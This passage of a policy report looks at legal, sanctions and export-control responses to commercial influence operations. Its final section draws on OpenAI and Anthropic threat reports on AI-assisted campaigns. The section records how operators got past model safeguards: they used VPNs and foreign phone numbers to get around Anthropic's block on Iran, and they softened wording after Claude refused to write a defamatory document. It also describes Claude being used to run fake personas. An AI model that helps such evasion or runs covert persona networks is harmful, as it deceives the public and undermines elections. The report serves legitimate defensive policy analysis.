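The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Paid political advertisements must carry a label, and viewers must be able to find out who paid for an advertisement, how much they paid, and which election it concerns. In the three months before a vote, sellers may accept only sponsors from within the EU, with some exceptions for foreign residents. The regulation places duties on agencies, publishers and platforms, with fines of up to 6 percent of annual turnover.

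Because the regulation does not require proof that a foreign government was involved, it is useful in cases like the one in Toulouse. On the weekend of the second round in March 2026, advertisements with François Piquemal's slogan and racist messages appeared on the second-hand clothes site Vinted, in the mobile game Candy Crush and on betting sites. His campaign manager told Schumann, in *French municipal elections hit with foreign interference allegations*, that they ran for about four hours. Nobody had publicly named a buyer, but someone must have sold the space, so an official could start with the seller's records.

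The EU's political advertising rules are weaker against fake accounts. A vendor paid to post through such accounts arguably provides political advertising, but it won't label the posts. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the rules. Their decision affects honest campaigns more than buyers who were already disguising their advertisements.

### Sanctions

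Governments can sanction vendors and their staff, even those living in a country that would never extradite them. The sanctions freeze any assets within the government's reach, ban travel and forbid its own citizens and companies to do business with those named. Governments can also sanction the client's officials. In 2020 the EU sanctioned Sergei Kiriyenko, to whom the Social Design Agency reported, over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but he was still supervising influence work two years later.

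Sanctions require much less proof than a criminal trial. A British minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is involved in the targeted activity. The US Treasury can rely on classified evidence. The EU's governments must give reasons for listing someone, and that person can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Officials can therefore use intelligence that would be too sensitive, or too weak, for a trial.

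France has its own asset freeze for interference, but the 2024 law that created it covers only acts committed at the request or on behalf of a foreign power, so the freeze does not apply to BlackCore without a state client.

Sanctions did not stop the Social Design Agency, and Meta kept taking its money. They work better when suppliers, including AI companies, check customers against sanctions lists, because serving a listed customer can be an offence. An influence company can get around these checks by changing its name or buying through someone else. BlackCore has no known registration in Israel, so officials would have to work out whom to list before they could sanction it.

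Governments also tend to spare their allies. All the sanctioned influence firms described so far worked for Russia. This is a political choice, since in 2024 the United States did sanction companies in the Intellexa group, a spyware vendor with offices in allied countries. The absence of sanctions is therefore poor evidence that a firm has done nothing wrong.

### Criminal cases

The best-known American prosecution of an influence vendor ended without a trial. In 2018 prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff had posed as Americans online before the 2016 election, along with 13 Russians and two companies accused of funding it. One of the two, Concord Management, hired American lawyers and demanded to see the evidence. Prosecutors dropped the case against Concord in March 2020, shortly before trial, arguing that proceeding risked exposing sensitive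 information and that Concord could escape any punishment because it had no presence in the United States.

Charges can expose how an operation worked even when the defendants are out of reach. In September 2024 prosecutors accused two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT of secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by popular conservative commentators. The two, who were in Russia, were charged with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. The company was not charged, and the commentators said they had been deceived.

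Convictions are more likely when the people doing the work live in the prosecuting country. In 2024 a Florida jury found four American activists guilty of conspiring to act as Russian agents, but acquitted three of them on a separate charge of acting as agents. All four received probation and community service. An appeals court upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026, according to *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) in The Militant, a socialist newspaper that considers the ruling an attack on free speech. The article describes the case as a FARA prosecution, but prosecutors used section 951. The defendants' political opinions were lawful, and the case depended on their agreement with a Russian client.

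The French inquiry will show what prosecutors can do when the client is unknown. Paris prosecutors opened it on their own initiative in May 2026, taking in separate inquiries from Marseille and Toulouse. The suspected crimes include espionage, election fraud using false news, and online advocacy of terrorism, according to *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections* (Stargardter, 2026). The prosecutors said that foreign interference meant acts by a foreign state, and that nobody had reported any suspicion of such acts. By that definition, a foreign company that commissioned the smears would not be guilty of foreign interference.

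French law may still reach a private client. The Ministry of Justice's *Circulaire relative à la mobilisation de l’autorité judiciaire* (2026), sent to prosecutors in January, explains that interference is not a separate crime. Prosecutors have to use other offences, and two of the main provisions cover foreign companies as well as states. One sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for dealing with a foreign power, company or organisation in a way that could harm the nation's fundamental interests. The other increases the penalty for many crimes committed to serve a foreign interest.

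The first offence suits influence work well. The ministry cites a 1918 ruling against a man who took foreign money to start a press campaign that favoured the enemy. Prosecutors need not show that the dealings succeeded, but they must prove that a foreign sponsor existed. That proof is missing in the BlackCore case, unless a court accepts BlackCore itself as the foreign company.

A court can convict someone of identity theft, cyberharassment or publishing deceptive AI-made images of a person without proof that a client was involved. The same is true of spreading false news to win votes, but the law requires that the lies diverted votes or made people abstain, and the French campaign had little visible reach. The maximum penalty for that offence is a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

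French law also has a remedy that does not require identifying who is responsible. In the three months before some national elections, a judge can order a halt within 48 hours to information that is plainly false, spreads on a massive scale by artificial means and clearly threatens the fairness of the vote. Nicolas Roche, the senior official responsible for Viginum, told members of parliament that France could not use this remedy in March because it does not cover municipal elections, according to Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026). He suggested extending it, and called the penalties for election lies "ridiculous".

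Another problem is that an election is usually over before the proof needed for a prosecution is available. At the same hearing, Marc-Antoine Brillant said his agency could tie a campaign to a known operator in six hours but might need two and a half months for a new one. He also said that it gathers indications, and that other services must supply the proof.

Prosecutors are still pursuing another French case, with suspects inside the country. La Lettre's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026) reports that a second investigating judge joined the case in October 2026, and that a lobbyist, a member of parliament and a journalist are formally under investigation over influence campaigns. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

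### When a company's acts count as a state's

One state can hold another legally responsible only for conduct that counts as the other's own. Soldiers are state organs, so anything the Pentagon's own staff posted about China's vaccine counts as US conduct. A private firm's posts count as a state's conduct only if something further links them to that state.

The usual test for whether a company's conduct counts as a state's is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The company must in fact have been acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. Funding the company is not one of these three criteria. Any one of them is enough, but it must relate to the act that the other country complains about.

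The International Court of Justice had applied a strict version of this idea in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington financed, trained, armed and helped to choose targets. The court held that this support was not enough to make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for mines in Nicaragua's harbours, because it had paid the men who laid them and they had acted on its instructions.

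The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later proposed a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility, and it would not suit a marketing agency well.

A state can avoid legal responsibility by keeping its instructions to a contractor vague. In an invented case, a ministry hires an agency for "strategic communications on bilateral relations". The agency's subcontractor makes up a story that an opposition candidate abused children and spreads it through 100 fake accounts. Bank records show the payment, and every newspaper names the ministry, but nobody at the ministry ordered the story or supervised the accounts. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The ministry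 is therefore not responsible under Article 8.

If an official had approved the story in a message that morning, the answer would change. Gambashidze's notes therefore matter more than an invoice would, because they record Kremlin officials reacting to particular articles. Citizen Lab suspected close supervision behind the accounts synchronised with Israel's strikes on Iran, and that could also meet the test if proved.

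Attributing a campaign to a state doesn't make the state legally responsible unless the campaign also breaks an international obligation. According to the same 1986 judgment, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion, and most lawyers doubt that ordinary propaganda is coercive. A state could therefore admit to a campaign of misleading articles and still have broken no clear rule. Helping to rig a vote count would be much easier to classify as coercion.

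A targeted government is usually left with diplomacy. Stargardter reported that France had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and help find the company's client. France could argue that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others, but governments disagree about whether that duty covers influence operations.

### Whether rules for hacking tools could be a model

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to set norms for the trade in commercial hacking tools. More than 20 states backed a voluntary code of practice in 2025. Under the code, governments should supervise their own use of such tools, check the vendors they buy from, control exports and act against irresponsible vendors.

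Several of these ideas would also apply to influence-for-hire. The markets look alike, with small firms selling to many governments and changing names after exposure. A government can refuse to hire any firm caught running fake accounts without having to prove a crime. It could also require prime contractors to name their subcontractors, which would have been useful in the case of the Pentagon's vaccine campaign.

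The main objection is that persuasion, unlike breaking into a phone, is often lawful speech. A government may pay an agency to argue its case abroad, and citizens have a right to hear it. A code that targeted "harmful narratives" would give censors an excuse to suppress speech, and governments that jail critics would want to sign it. The use of fake names doesn't prove that an operation is illegitimate either, since dissidents need them.

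A narrower code could avoid this objection if it covered only what states buy and the methods their vendors use. Signatories could promise not to pay for impersonation of real people or news outlets, networks of invented citizens, or stolen private messages, whatever the campaign's message. Such a code would not restrict open advocacy or private people who post under a pseudonym.

A voluntary code would also restrict the governments most likely to write it, which may be the greater obstacle. The Pentagon was still buying clandestine influence services in 2024, and Israel, home to several well-known vendors of spyware and influence operations, was not among the original signatories of the Pall Mall declaration. The code would probably do little to stop Russia or BlackCore. Its value would be in giving officials an agreed reason to drop a vendor that works for friendly governments.

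### Matching the evidence to the measure

An official should start with the measures that current evidence supports and add others as the evidence improves. Each row of the table assumes stronger evidence about the client than the row above it.

| What the evidence shows | Measure it can support | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fake accounts, operator unknown | Public warning, platform removal, a French 48-hour order in some national elections | Accounts and websites | The operator can start again |
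| Unlabelled paid political advertising, buyer unknown | EU advertising rules | The seller, then the buyer | Misses most unpaid posts |
| Vendor identified, client unknown | Charges for impersonation, harassment or election fraud | Vendor and staff | Suspects are often abroad |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect work for a foreign state | Sanctions | Vendor, staff and the client's officials | New names; allies are seldom listed |
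| Contract, payment or request from a foreign client, for work done in the country | Registration laws, with a court order or fine | Vendor and local subcontractors | Depends on the country's definition of a client |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a knowing agreement with a foreign government | Prosecution as an unregistered agent | Individuals within reach | US policy since 2025 favours espionage cases |
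| State instructions or effective control over the particular operation, and a breach of international law | A legal claim against the state | The client state | Vague contracts, and propaganda is rarely a clear breach |

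## Applying export controls to influence companies

Export controls restrict what a vendor can buy, so in principle they could stop an influence campaign before it starts, whereas sanctions and prosecutions target people who have already run one. But governments designed export controls for weapons, machine tools and computer chips, and an influence company needs little that is on any control list.

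### Items, recipients and uses

Anyone selling abroad has to check what the product is, who will receive it and what the buyer will do with it. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. They apply to American goods anywhere in the world, so a dealer in Malaysia who resells an American server to China may need a US licence.

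Lists of controlled items describe them by their technical features. For AI chips the measure is "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. Any AI chip that scores 4,800 or more is on the list, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia's H200, a common chip in AI data centres, scores about 15,800.

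Some export controls apply to listed companies and people. The US Entity List had more than 3,400 entries by September 2025, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data. Suppliers usually need a licence to send a listed recipient anything the regulations cover, including ordinary office computers.

End-use rules apply when a seller knows, or has good reason to know, that a product will serve a forbidden purpose. One covers military intelligence agencies in China and several other countries, and names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Americans may not support that bureau without a licence, even if they send it no goods. GoLaxy claimed in its pitch to the Chinese Academy of Sciences that the bureau had deployed parts of GoPro, its system for running fake accounts. GoLaxy may have been boasting, but a supplier who had read the pitch could hardly deny having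 good reason to know of the bureau's involvement.

The regulations do not cover published material. With some exceptions for encryption, anyone may export software or information that is already freely available to the public.

### GoLaxy's computers and its owners

GoLaxy's design document for the profiling part of GoPro recommends modest servers, with an eight-core processor and 64 gigabytes of memory, running CentOS, Java and Tomcat, which anyone can download. None of this is on the export-control list of advanced chips.

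The recipient matters more than the product. The United States put Sugon, GoLaxy's largest shareholder, on the Entity List in 2019 and added the Institute of Computing Technology, which founded GoLaxy, in December 2022. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) marks both as blacklisted, but not GoLaxy. An American company therefore needed a licence to sell the institute an ordinary server, but could sell the same server to GoLaxy without one, provided it did not know that the server was going to the institute's laboratory or to military intelligence. The laboratory supplied the servers for the profiling system, so the institute's listing would have hindered that supply. But GoLaxy was already promoting GoPro in about 2020, before the institute was listed.

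Being listed did not completely cut Sugon off from US technology either. In March 2025 the United States listed several companies for supplying it with Intel and Nvidia hardware and Microsoft software, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Sugon had been on the list for almost six years by then.

A rule published in September 2025 would have extended the Entity List to any company in which listed firms together hold at least 50 percent. The institute holds 20 percent of GoLaxy, so Sugon would need to hold at least 30 percent for the rule to cover GoLaxy. Washington suspended the rule after about six weeks. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing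 room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to trade relations with Beijing, so the extension does not reflect a judgement about companies like GoLaxy. Suppliers should find out the size of Sugon's stake before the suspension ends.

GoLaxy would need better chips to run a large language model. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips, even for an office in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on granting those licences in January 2026. Officials now decide case by case on sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China, instead of presuming a refusal.

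### The 2026 rule on rented computing power

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

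The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, counted across data centres that work as one system. Owners who start serving such customers later also need a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one.

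The threshold equals about 760 H200 chips, far more than an influence campaign needs. At roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per comment, a vendor producing the 280,000 comments a day that Russia's Social Design Agency claimed would need to generate 28 million tokens a day, or about 320 a second. One server with eight H200s, about 1 percent of the threshold, can generate thousands of tokens a second with a mid-sized open-weight model if it handles many requests at once.

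GoLaxy could still lose access even if it is one of many tenants, because the threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. It could then move to a smaller data centre, or to a Chinese one that uses Chinese-made chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers, alongside weapons development and cyber-espionage. But the bureau mainly aims to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop buyers from evading chip restrictions through third countries. The rule exempts the commercial systems that determine what users see in online shops and on social media, although influence operators try to manipulate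 those systems.

### Closed models and open weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced an export control on the most advanced closed-weight AI models (Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025). It covered a model's weights, the files of numbers that make it work, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this control, and in November 2026 it formally removed the entry for model weights.

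That control would not have stopped GoLaxy from using ChatGPT or Claude. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep the weights on their own servers and send customers only the answers. The bureau has long held that letting someone abroad use hosted software is not an export if the user cannot download the code. By the same reasoning, putting GoLaxy on the Entity List would not make it illegal for an American company to sell it a chatbot account.

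Treasury sanctions would legally bar GoLaxy from using American chatbots, because they cover services as well as goods. An official who wants such a ban should therefore ask for the kind of sanctions imposed on the Social Design Agency. For now, the model providers' own rules on Chinese ownership restrict GoLaxy's access more than export law does.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. An American company needs no licence to put a model's files online for anyone to download, because that counts as publishing them. The 2025 rule would also have exempted open weights. GoLaxy doesn't need an American model anyway. According to the German Marshall Fund, it credits DeepSeek's products with improving its monitoring. No export takes place when one Chinese company uses another's model inside China, so no export licence is required.

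The United States could put DeepSeek on the Entity List but had not done so by June 2026 (Malay Mail, 2026). A listing would limit what DeepSeek could buy from Americans but would not remove copies of its models from GoLaxy's servers. Malay Mail also reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities from Claude to improve their own models. If so, GoLaxy may benefit indirectly from a closed model that it could not have obtained openly.

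### Buying data and collecting it

Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has forbidden Americans to sell bulk sensitive data about Americans to buyers in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies that such buyers control. The threshold for bulk depends on the type of data. For example, it is more than 1,000 devices for precise location, and more than 100,000 people for linked identifiers such as phone numbers matched with advertising codes. The rule covers any amount of data marketed as describing US government employees. Sellers must also make other foreign buyers promise not to resell the data to the listed countries.

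The rule would stop a Chinese influence company from buying a detailed file on American voters from an American data broker. It would not have stopped most of what GoLaxy's files describe. The company collected its Twitter profiles and posts itself, and the rule exempts data widely available to the public. The rule does not cover the household records from Taiwan because they are not about Americans. It would apply to the profiles of members of Congress only if an American had sold GoLaxy the data.

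A vendor in a friendly country faces far fewer limits. Cambridge Analytica, whose parent company was British, relied largely on commercial data for its American work. A similar company in London or Tel Aviv could still buy such data today if it obeyed privacy laws and did not pass the data to a listed country.

### Skills, accounts and internet addresses

Mareike Ohlberg, who wrote the German Marshall Fund's report, urges Western countries not to contribute knowledge, funding or technology to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' work on social media manipulation. US export regulations do little to restrict the sharing of knowledge, because they don't cover ordinary university teaching or openly published research, but universities can still refuse partnerships. GoLaxy also has nearly 1,000 staff of its own, according to The Record.

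GoLaxy's staff complained that they lacked internet addresses for their fake accounts. Ohlberg describes a method that makes this shortage worse, because each invented person posts from a single device with a stable address. No export control list treats ordinary phones or internet connections as sensitive, so the platforms' own checks put more pressure on this part of the business than export controls do.

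If every rule of December 2026 had already been in force in 2020, GoLaxy could probably still have built GoPro.

| What GoLaxy needs | Relevant US rule | What the rule would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | Entity List | Unlicensed American sales to the institute or Sugon, but not to GoLaxy itself |
| Advanced chips | Licence for companies with Chinese parents | Large purchases, which the profiling system did not need |
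| Rented computing power | November 2026 rule | Little at GoLaxy's likely scale |
| Closed models | No export control on online use | Nothing |
| Open-weight models | Exemption for published software | Nothing |
| Personal data | Ban on bulk sales | Purchases from American brokers, but not collection from websites |
| Outside advice | Rule on support for military intelligence | Americans knowingly helping the Joint Staff bureau |
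| Accounts and internet addresses | None aimed at them | Nothing |

### Who licenses BlackCore's training in Angola

Vendors in Israel and the West raise the opposite problem because they are the exporters. Most export controls cover goods, software and technical information, but BlackCore's course for Angolan government employees, which Citizen Lab identified, was a service.

Israel's 2007 defence export law does cover services. Companies need the defence ministry's permission to sell defence equipment and know-how, or training connected with either. Spyware needs this permission too, and since 2021 foreign buyers of Israeli cyber and intelligence systems have had to promise to use them only against terrorism and serious crime. Teaching officials to run fake Facebook accounts does not obviously fall under the law. The ministry would have a stronger case for requiring permission if the instructors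 were teaching the methods of Israel's own forces, because the law's definition of know-how includes how security forces operate. The public account of the Angolan course does not show whether they were, and BlackCore has no known registration in Israel for the ministry to check.

An influence vendor can also appear respectable to defence officials. The Guardian reported in 2023 that Tal Hanan, the head of Team Jorge, seemed to have done some of his work through Demoman International, a company listed on a defence ministry website that promoted exports. Such a listing is not a licence to run fake accounts, and the report did not establish that the ministry had approved their use.

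If BlackCore were based in the European Union, it would probably not need a licence for the course either. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation counts training as technical assistance, but requires a licence only when the training concerns listed items and certain military or weapons uses. A separate clause requires a licence for unlisted surveillance tools when the authorities tell an exporter that they may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters who discover this themselves must report it. The clause covers only products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through their data. Software like GoLaxy's profiling system might qualify if a European firm sold it to a secret police force, but a tool that writes and posts comments would not.

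These laws draw on common control lists agreed by the 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose entry for internet surveillance systems expressly excludes systems designed for marketing. This is a further obstacle because influence software is often marketing software, and BlackCore advertised itself to political campaigns as well as governments.

An American company would need a State Department licence to train a foreign army's psychological operations unit, because US arms rules cover military training of foreign forces even when no weapon is involved. It would not normally need a licence to train the same country's press officers.

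Switzerland comes closest to a general control on influence services. Under a law in force since 2015, Swiss companies must notify the government before they provide certain security services abroad, including training security forces and gathering intelligence. That could apply to the Swiss firm Alp Services, which sent Emirati intelligence the names of more than 1,000 people in Europe. It would apply less clearly to a company that only published articles. No regime in this group clearly requires a licence for BlackCore's work in Angola, unless the trainees or the methods came from the security forces.

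### Whether to license influence services

A licence requirement would make prosecution much simpler. Prosecutors would have to show only that a vendor had supplied a foreign government without permission, not that anyone believed the posts or that a crime had taken place abroad. Officials would also learn about contracts before a campaign began. Training deserves particular attention because the client keeps the skills after the vendor leaves.

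Controls on persuasion services have precedents. Since 2022 the EU has forbidden its companies to provide public relations, advertising and opinion-polling services to the Russian government or to companies in Russia. The ban doesn't require a definition of propaganda because it depends on who the customer is.

Britain may have gone further until 2015 by controlling exports of SCL's method for analysing target audiences. Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica executive, told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that she had found documents indicating this. The documents came from SCL's co-founder, who had good reason to make the method sound like a weapon, so her account needs confirmation from government records.

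The first difficulty in drafting a wider control is defining what it covers. The software that schedules a shoe company's posts can also schedule a fake citizen's, and Hanover's supplier Res sells chatbot visibility to ordinary businesses. A control-list entry broad enough to catch BlackCore's tools would burden thousands of advertising firms, while a narrow one would encourage vendors to rename their products to evade the control. Drafters could avoid part of this problem by controlling a practice, such as running networks of fake personas for a foreign government, rather than software.

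Free speech is a more serious objection in the United States, where courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. Congress has also protected the export of informational materials from trade embargoes since 1988. A licence requirement for teaching deception to a foreign police force would be more likely to survive in court than one for writing articles, but a government could still use it against an agency working for a foreign opposition party.

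The case for export controls is also weaker because customers can find substitutes for the companies they hire. Dozens of fake accounts were praising Angola's president before BlackCore's website existed, so Angola's government had other suppliers or could do the work itself. Open-weight models have reduced the need for hired writers who know foreign languages. The availability of substitutes matters less if a licence is meant to stop a country's own companies from taking part, which is a reasonable aim.

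The hardest problem may be that allies are among the exporters. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide by consensus, and Russia is one of them, so a new entry on its control lists is unlikely. National licensing leaves each government to judge its own vendors by its own foreign policy. Israel had licensed exports by the spyware company NSO Group when the United States put the company on the Entity List in November 2021. Similarly, a government could license an influence campaign against a friendly country. A US listing would also hurt BlackCore less than it hurt NSO, because BlackCore relied on website hosting and social media accounts, which are mostly services, while the Entity List restricts goods, software and technology.

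A workable first step would be to require a licence for any company that trains or equips a foreign government's staff to run accounts under false identities, with an exception for openly labelled work. This rule would have covered the course in Angola, but it would not cover vendors that work for their own governments, such as GoLaxy in China and General Dynamics IT in the United States.

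## What AI companies can detect, and what they have banned

Export rules do not stop an influence company from renting a closed AI model, so in practice the model provider has to notice what that customer is doing. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on the campaigns it finds, and Anthropic has done the same since 2025. Their main reports of 2026 describe 18 campaigns.

### What a provider can see

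A provider can read what customers type, what the model answers and any files they upload. It also has account records, such as sign-up and payment details, internet addresses and times of use. Investigators usually have to combine several of these. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes accounts that drafted emails inviting US officials to paid consultations with Nimbus Hub, supposedly a Hong Kong firm. The users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, although Hong Kong mostly uses traditional ones, and they kept mainland office hours. Their internet addresses were less useful because they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. This evidence suggests that the users were in mainland China but does not show who employed them.

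AI companies often learn more from the office paperwork that users give a chatbot. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions to publish 20 posts a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates. Another user, probably in Russia, pasted in a manager's edits. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They then told Claude where they worked and had it prepare documents with their institutions' names in the footer.

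Influence groups' internal reports need the same caution as the Social Design Agency's reports to the Kremlin. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that one group's claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because its members took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Investigators trace where AI-written text was posted by searching the web for the same wording. OpenAI did this with seven tweets that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian Telegram network, had produced from one prompt. It found six of them, each on a different X account. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The size of the account probably affected the number of views much more than the AI-written text did.

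The provider rarely learns who is paying for the campaign. A contractor normally pays for its own account, so the billing details identify only the contractor, or only a reseller if the contractor bought access through one. The provider also sees only the work that users give to its own model. For example, the user with the Russian manager asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

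Some discoveries began with a tip. Meta alerted OpenAI to that same user. Anthropic learned of the Russian operation in the Central African Republic from a research group, All Eyes on Wagner, and of one in Kenya from OpenAI. The models refused some requests, but that did not always stop the work. When Claude objected to a document as political defamation, the Turkish company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri softened the wording and continued.

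### Four commercial cases from 2024 and 2025

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five campaigns from China, Iran, Israel and Russia. Most were simple and used its models to write and translate posts and comments, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. STOIC, the Tel Aviv marketing firm, ran the Israeli campaign. It generated articles and comments, mostly about the war in Gaza, and biographies for the invented people who posted them. In May it also began attacking India's governing party during the country's election, and OpenAI stopped some of this activity within a day.

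OpenAI named the company but did not name a client. The New York Times, using evidence that OpenAI could not have found in ChatGPT's records, linked the company to Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and put the ministry's spending at about $2 million. The minister denied the link.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a case involving Comm&Sense, a marketing firm in the Philippines. Accounts linked to the firm produced batches of very short comments for Facebook and TikTok in English and Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and criticised his vice president, Sara Duterte. The evidence points to a contractor, but OpenAI did not say who had hired it. The president's office, his party and a private supporter would all have had a motive.

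"Vague Focus", from the same edition, is harder to classify. Users who appeared to be in China posed as journalists and as analysts at a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group, and approached people in the West for information. They also used ChatGPT to work on marketing material that advertised fake social media campaigns and the recruitment of intelligence sources. Such material suggests a contractor looking for buyers, but an intelligence service could also produce it to make a front company look real.

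The case Anthropic reported in 2025 came closest to automating the whole job. A commercial service ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients, whose aims included promoting the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and supporting politicians in Kenya. Each persona had a file recording its political views and past activity. The service's software showed Claude a real person's post, and Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, and wrote any comment in the persona's language and style. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral.

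Anthropic thought the service's methods resembled those of state campaigns but did not identify a government behind it. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked a campaign that Anthropic had exposed that year, apparently this one, to an actor that OpenAI had banned in 2024 under the name "A2Z". The operator had moved from ChatGPT to Claude.

### The 2026 reports

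After its February report, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. Anthropic's September report covers nine influence campaigns that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Campaign | Reported by | Evidence points to | Main reason |
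|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an accused cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI, February | Contractor, for part of the work | A for-hire operator in Pakistan |
| Anti-Western articles in Africa | OpenAI, February | Neither | A Russian-speaking manager, employer unknown |
| Posts for Rybar and other accounts | OpenAI, February | Contractor | A list of services for unnamed clients |
| Attacks on Japan's prime minister and Chinese dissidents | OpenAI, February | State staff | A user tied to Chinese law enforcement |
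| Posts against US data centres | OpenAI, June | Contractor | Probably staff of a private Chinese company |
| Cartoons against US tariffs | OpenAI, June | Neither | Police vocabulary, but no known employer |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August | Neither | Users in Russia, employer unknown |
| Fake research centre in Latin America | OpenAI, October | Neither | Possible link to a former Wagner network |
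| Articles under seven false names | OpenAI, October | Contractor, tentatively | Looked like hired work, firm unknown |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September | State | Run for a group under Russian intelligence |
| LKM's fake news sites | Anthropic, September | Contractor | An advertising agency's account |
| BBS's platform for Malaysia | Anthropic, September | Contractor | A technology company selling access |
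| Russian state media desks | Anthropic, September | State staff, with a contractor | Output matched published material |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Anthropic, September | State staff | Users named their institutions |
| Fake news for Bangladesh's Awami League | Anthropic, September | Neither | One operator, no proven link to the party |
| Iranian opposition in exile | Anthropic, September | Neither | Staff of the opposition's own media |
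| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Anthropic, September | Contractor, tentatively | Same method used for shop brands |
| Campaign for the UAE | Anthropic, September | State | Linked to officials with high confidence |

Evidence links seven of the 18 campaigns, at least tentatively, to hired work, and five to a state. The providers did not name a client for any of the seven. OpenAI could say only that the company behind the data-centre campaign worked for Chinese provincial governments. The company's staff posed online as ordinary Americans worried about electricity bills. They also uploaded a plan for building believable Facebook accounts and keeping backups in case Facebook deleted them.

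The state cases are easier to trace mainly because officials described their own work. The user tied to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including false reports to get dissidents' accounts suspended. OpenAI then found traces that fit the progress reports. For example, one mentioned a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and such obituaries had spread online in August 2023.

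The UAE case shows how hard it can be to tell an official from a consultant. One person ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Standing instructions for Claude named senior Emirati officials as the intended readers. That is good evidence of whom the work was for, but a consultant's files for the same officials would look much the same. Anthropic is also inconsistent about whether speeches the operator had Claude write for the UN Human Rights Council were delivered. In its summary of trends, it describes testimony delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. An investigator could check this against the Council's broadcasts of its sessions.

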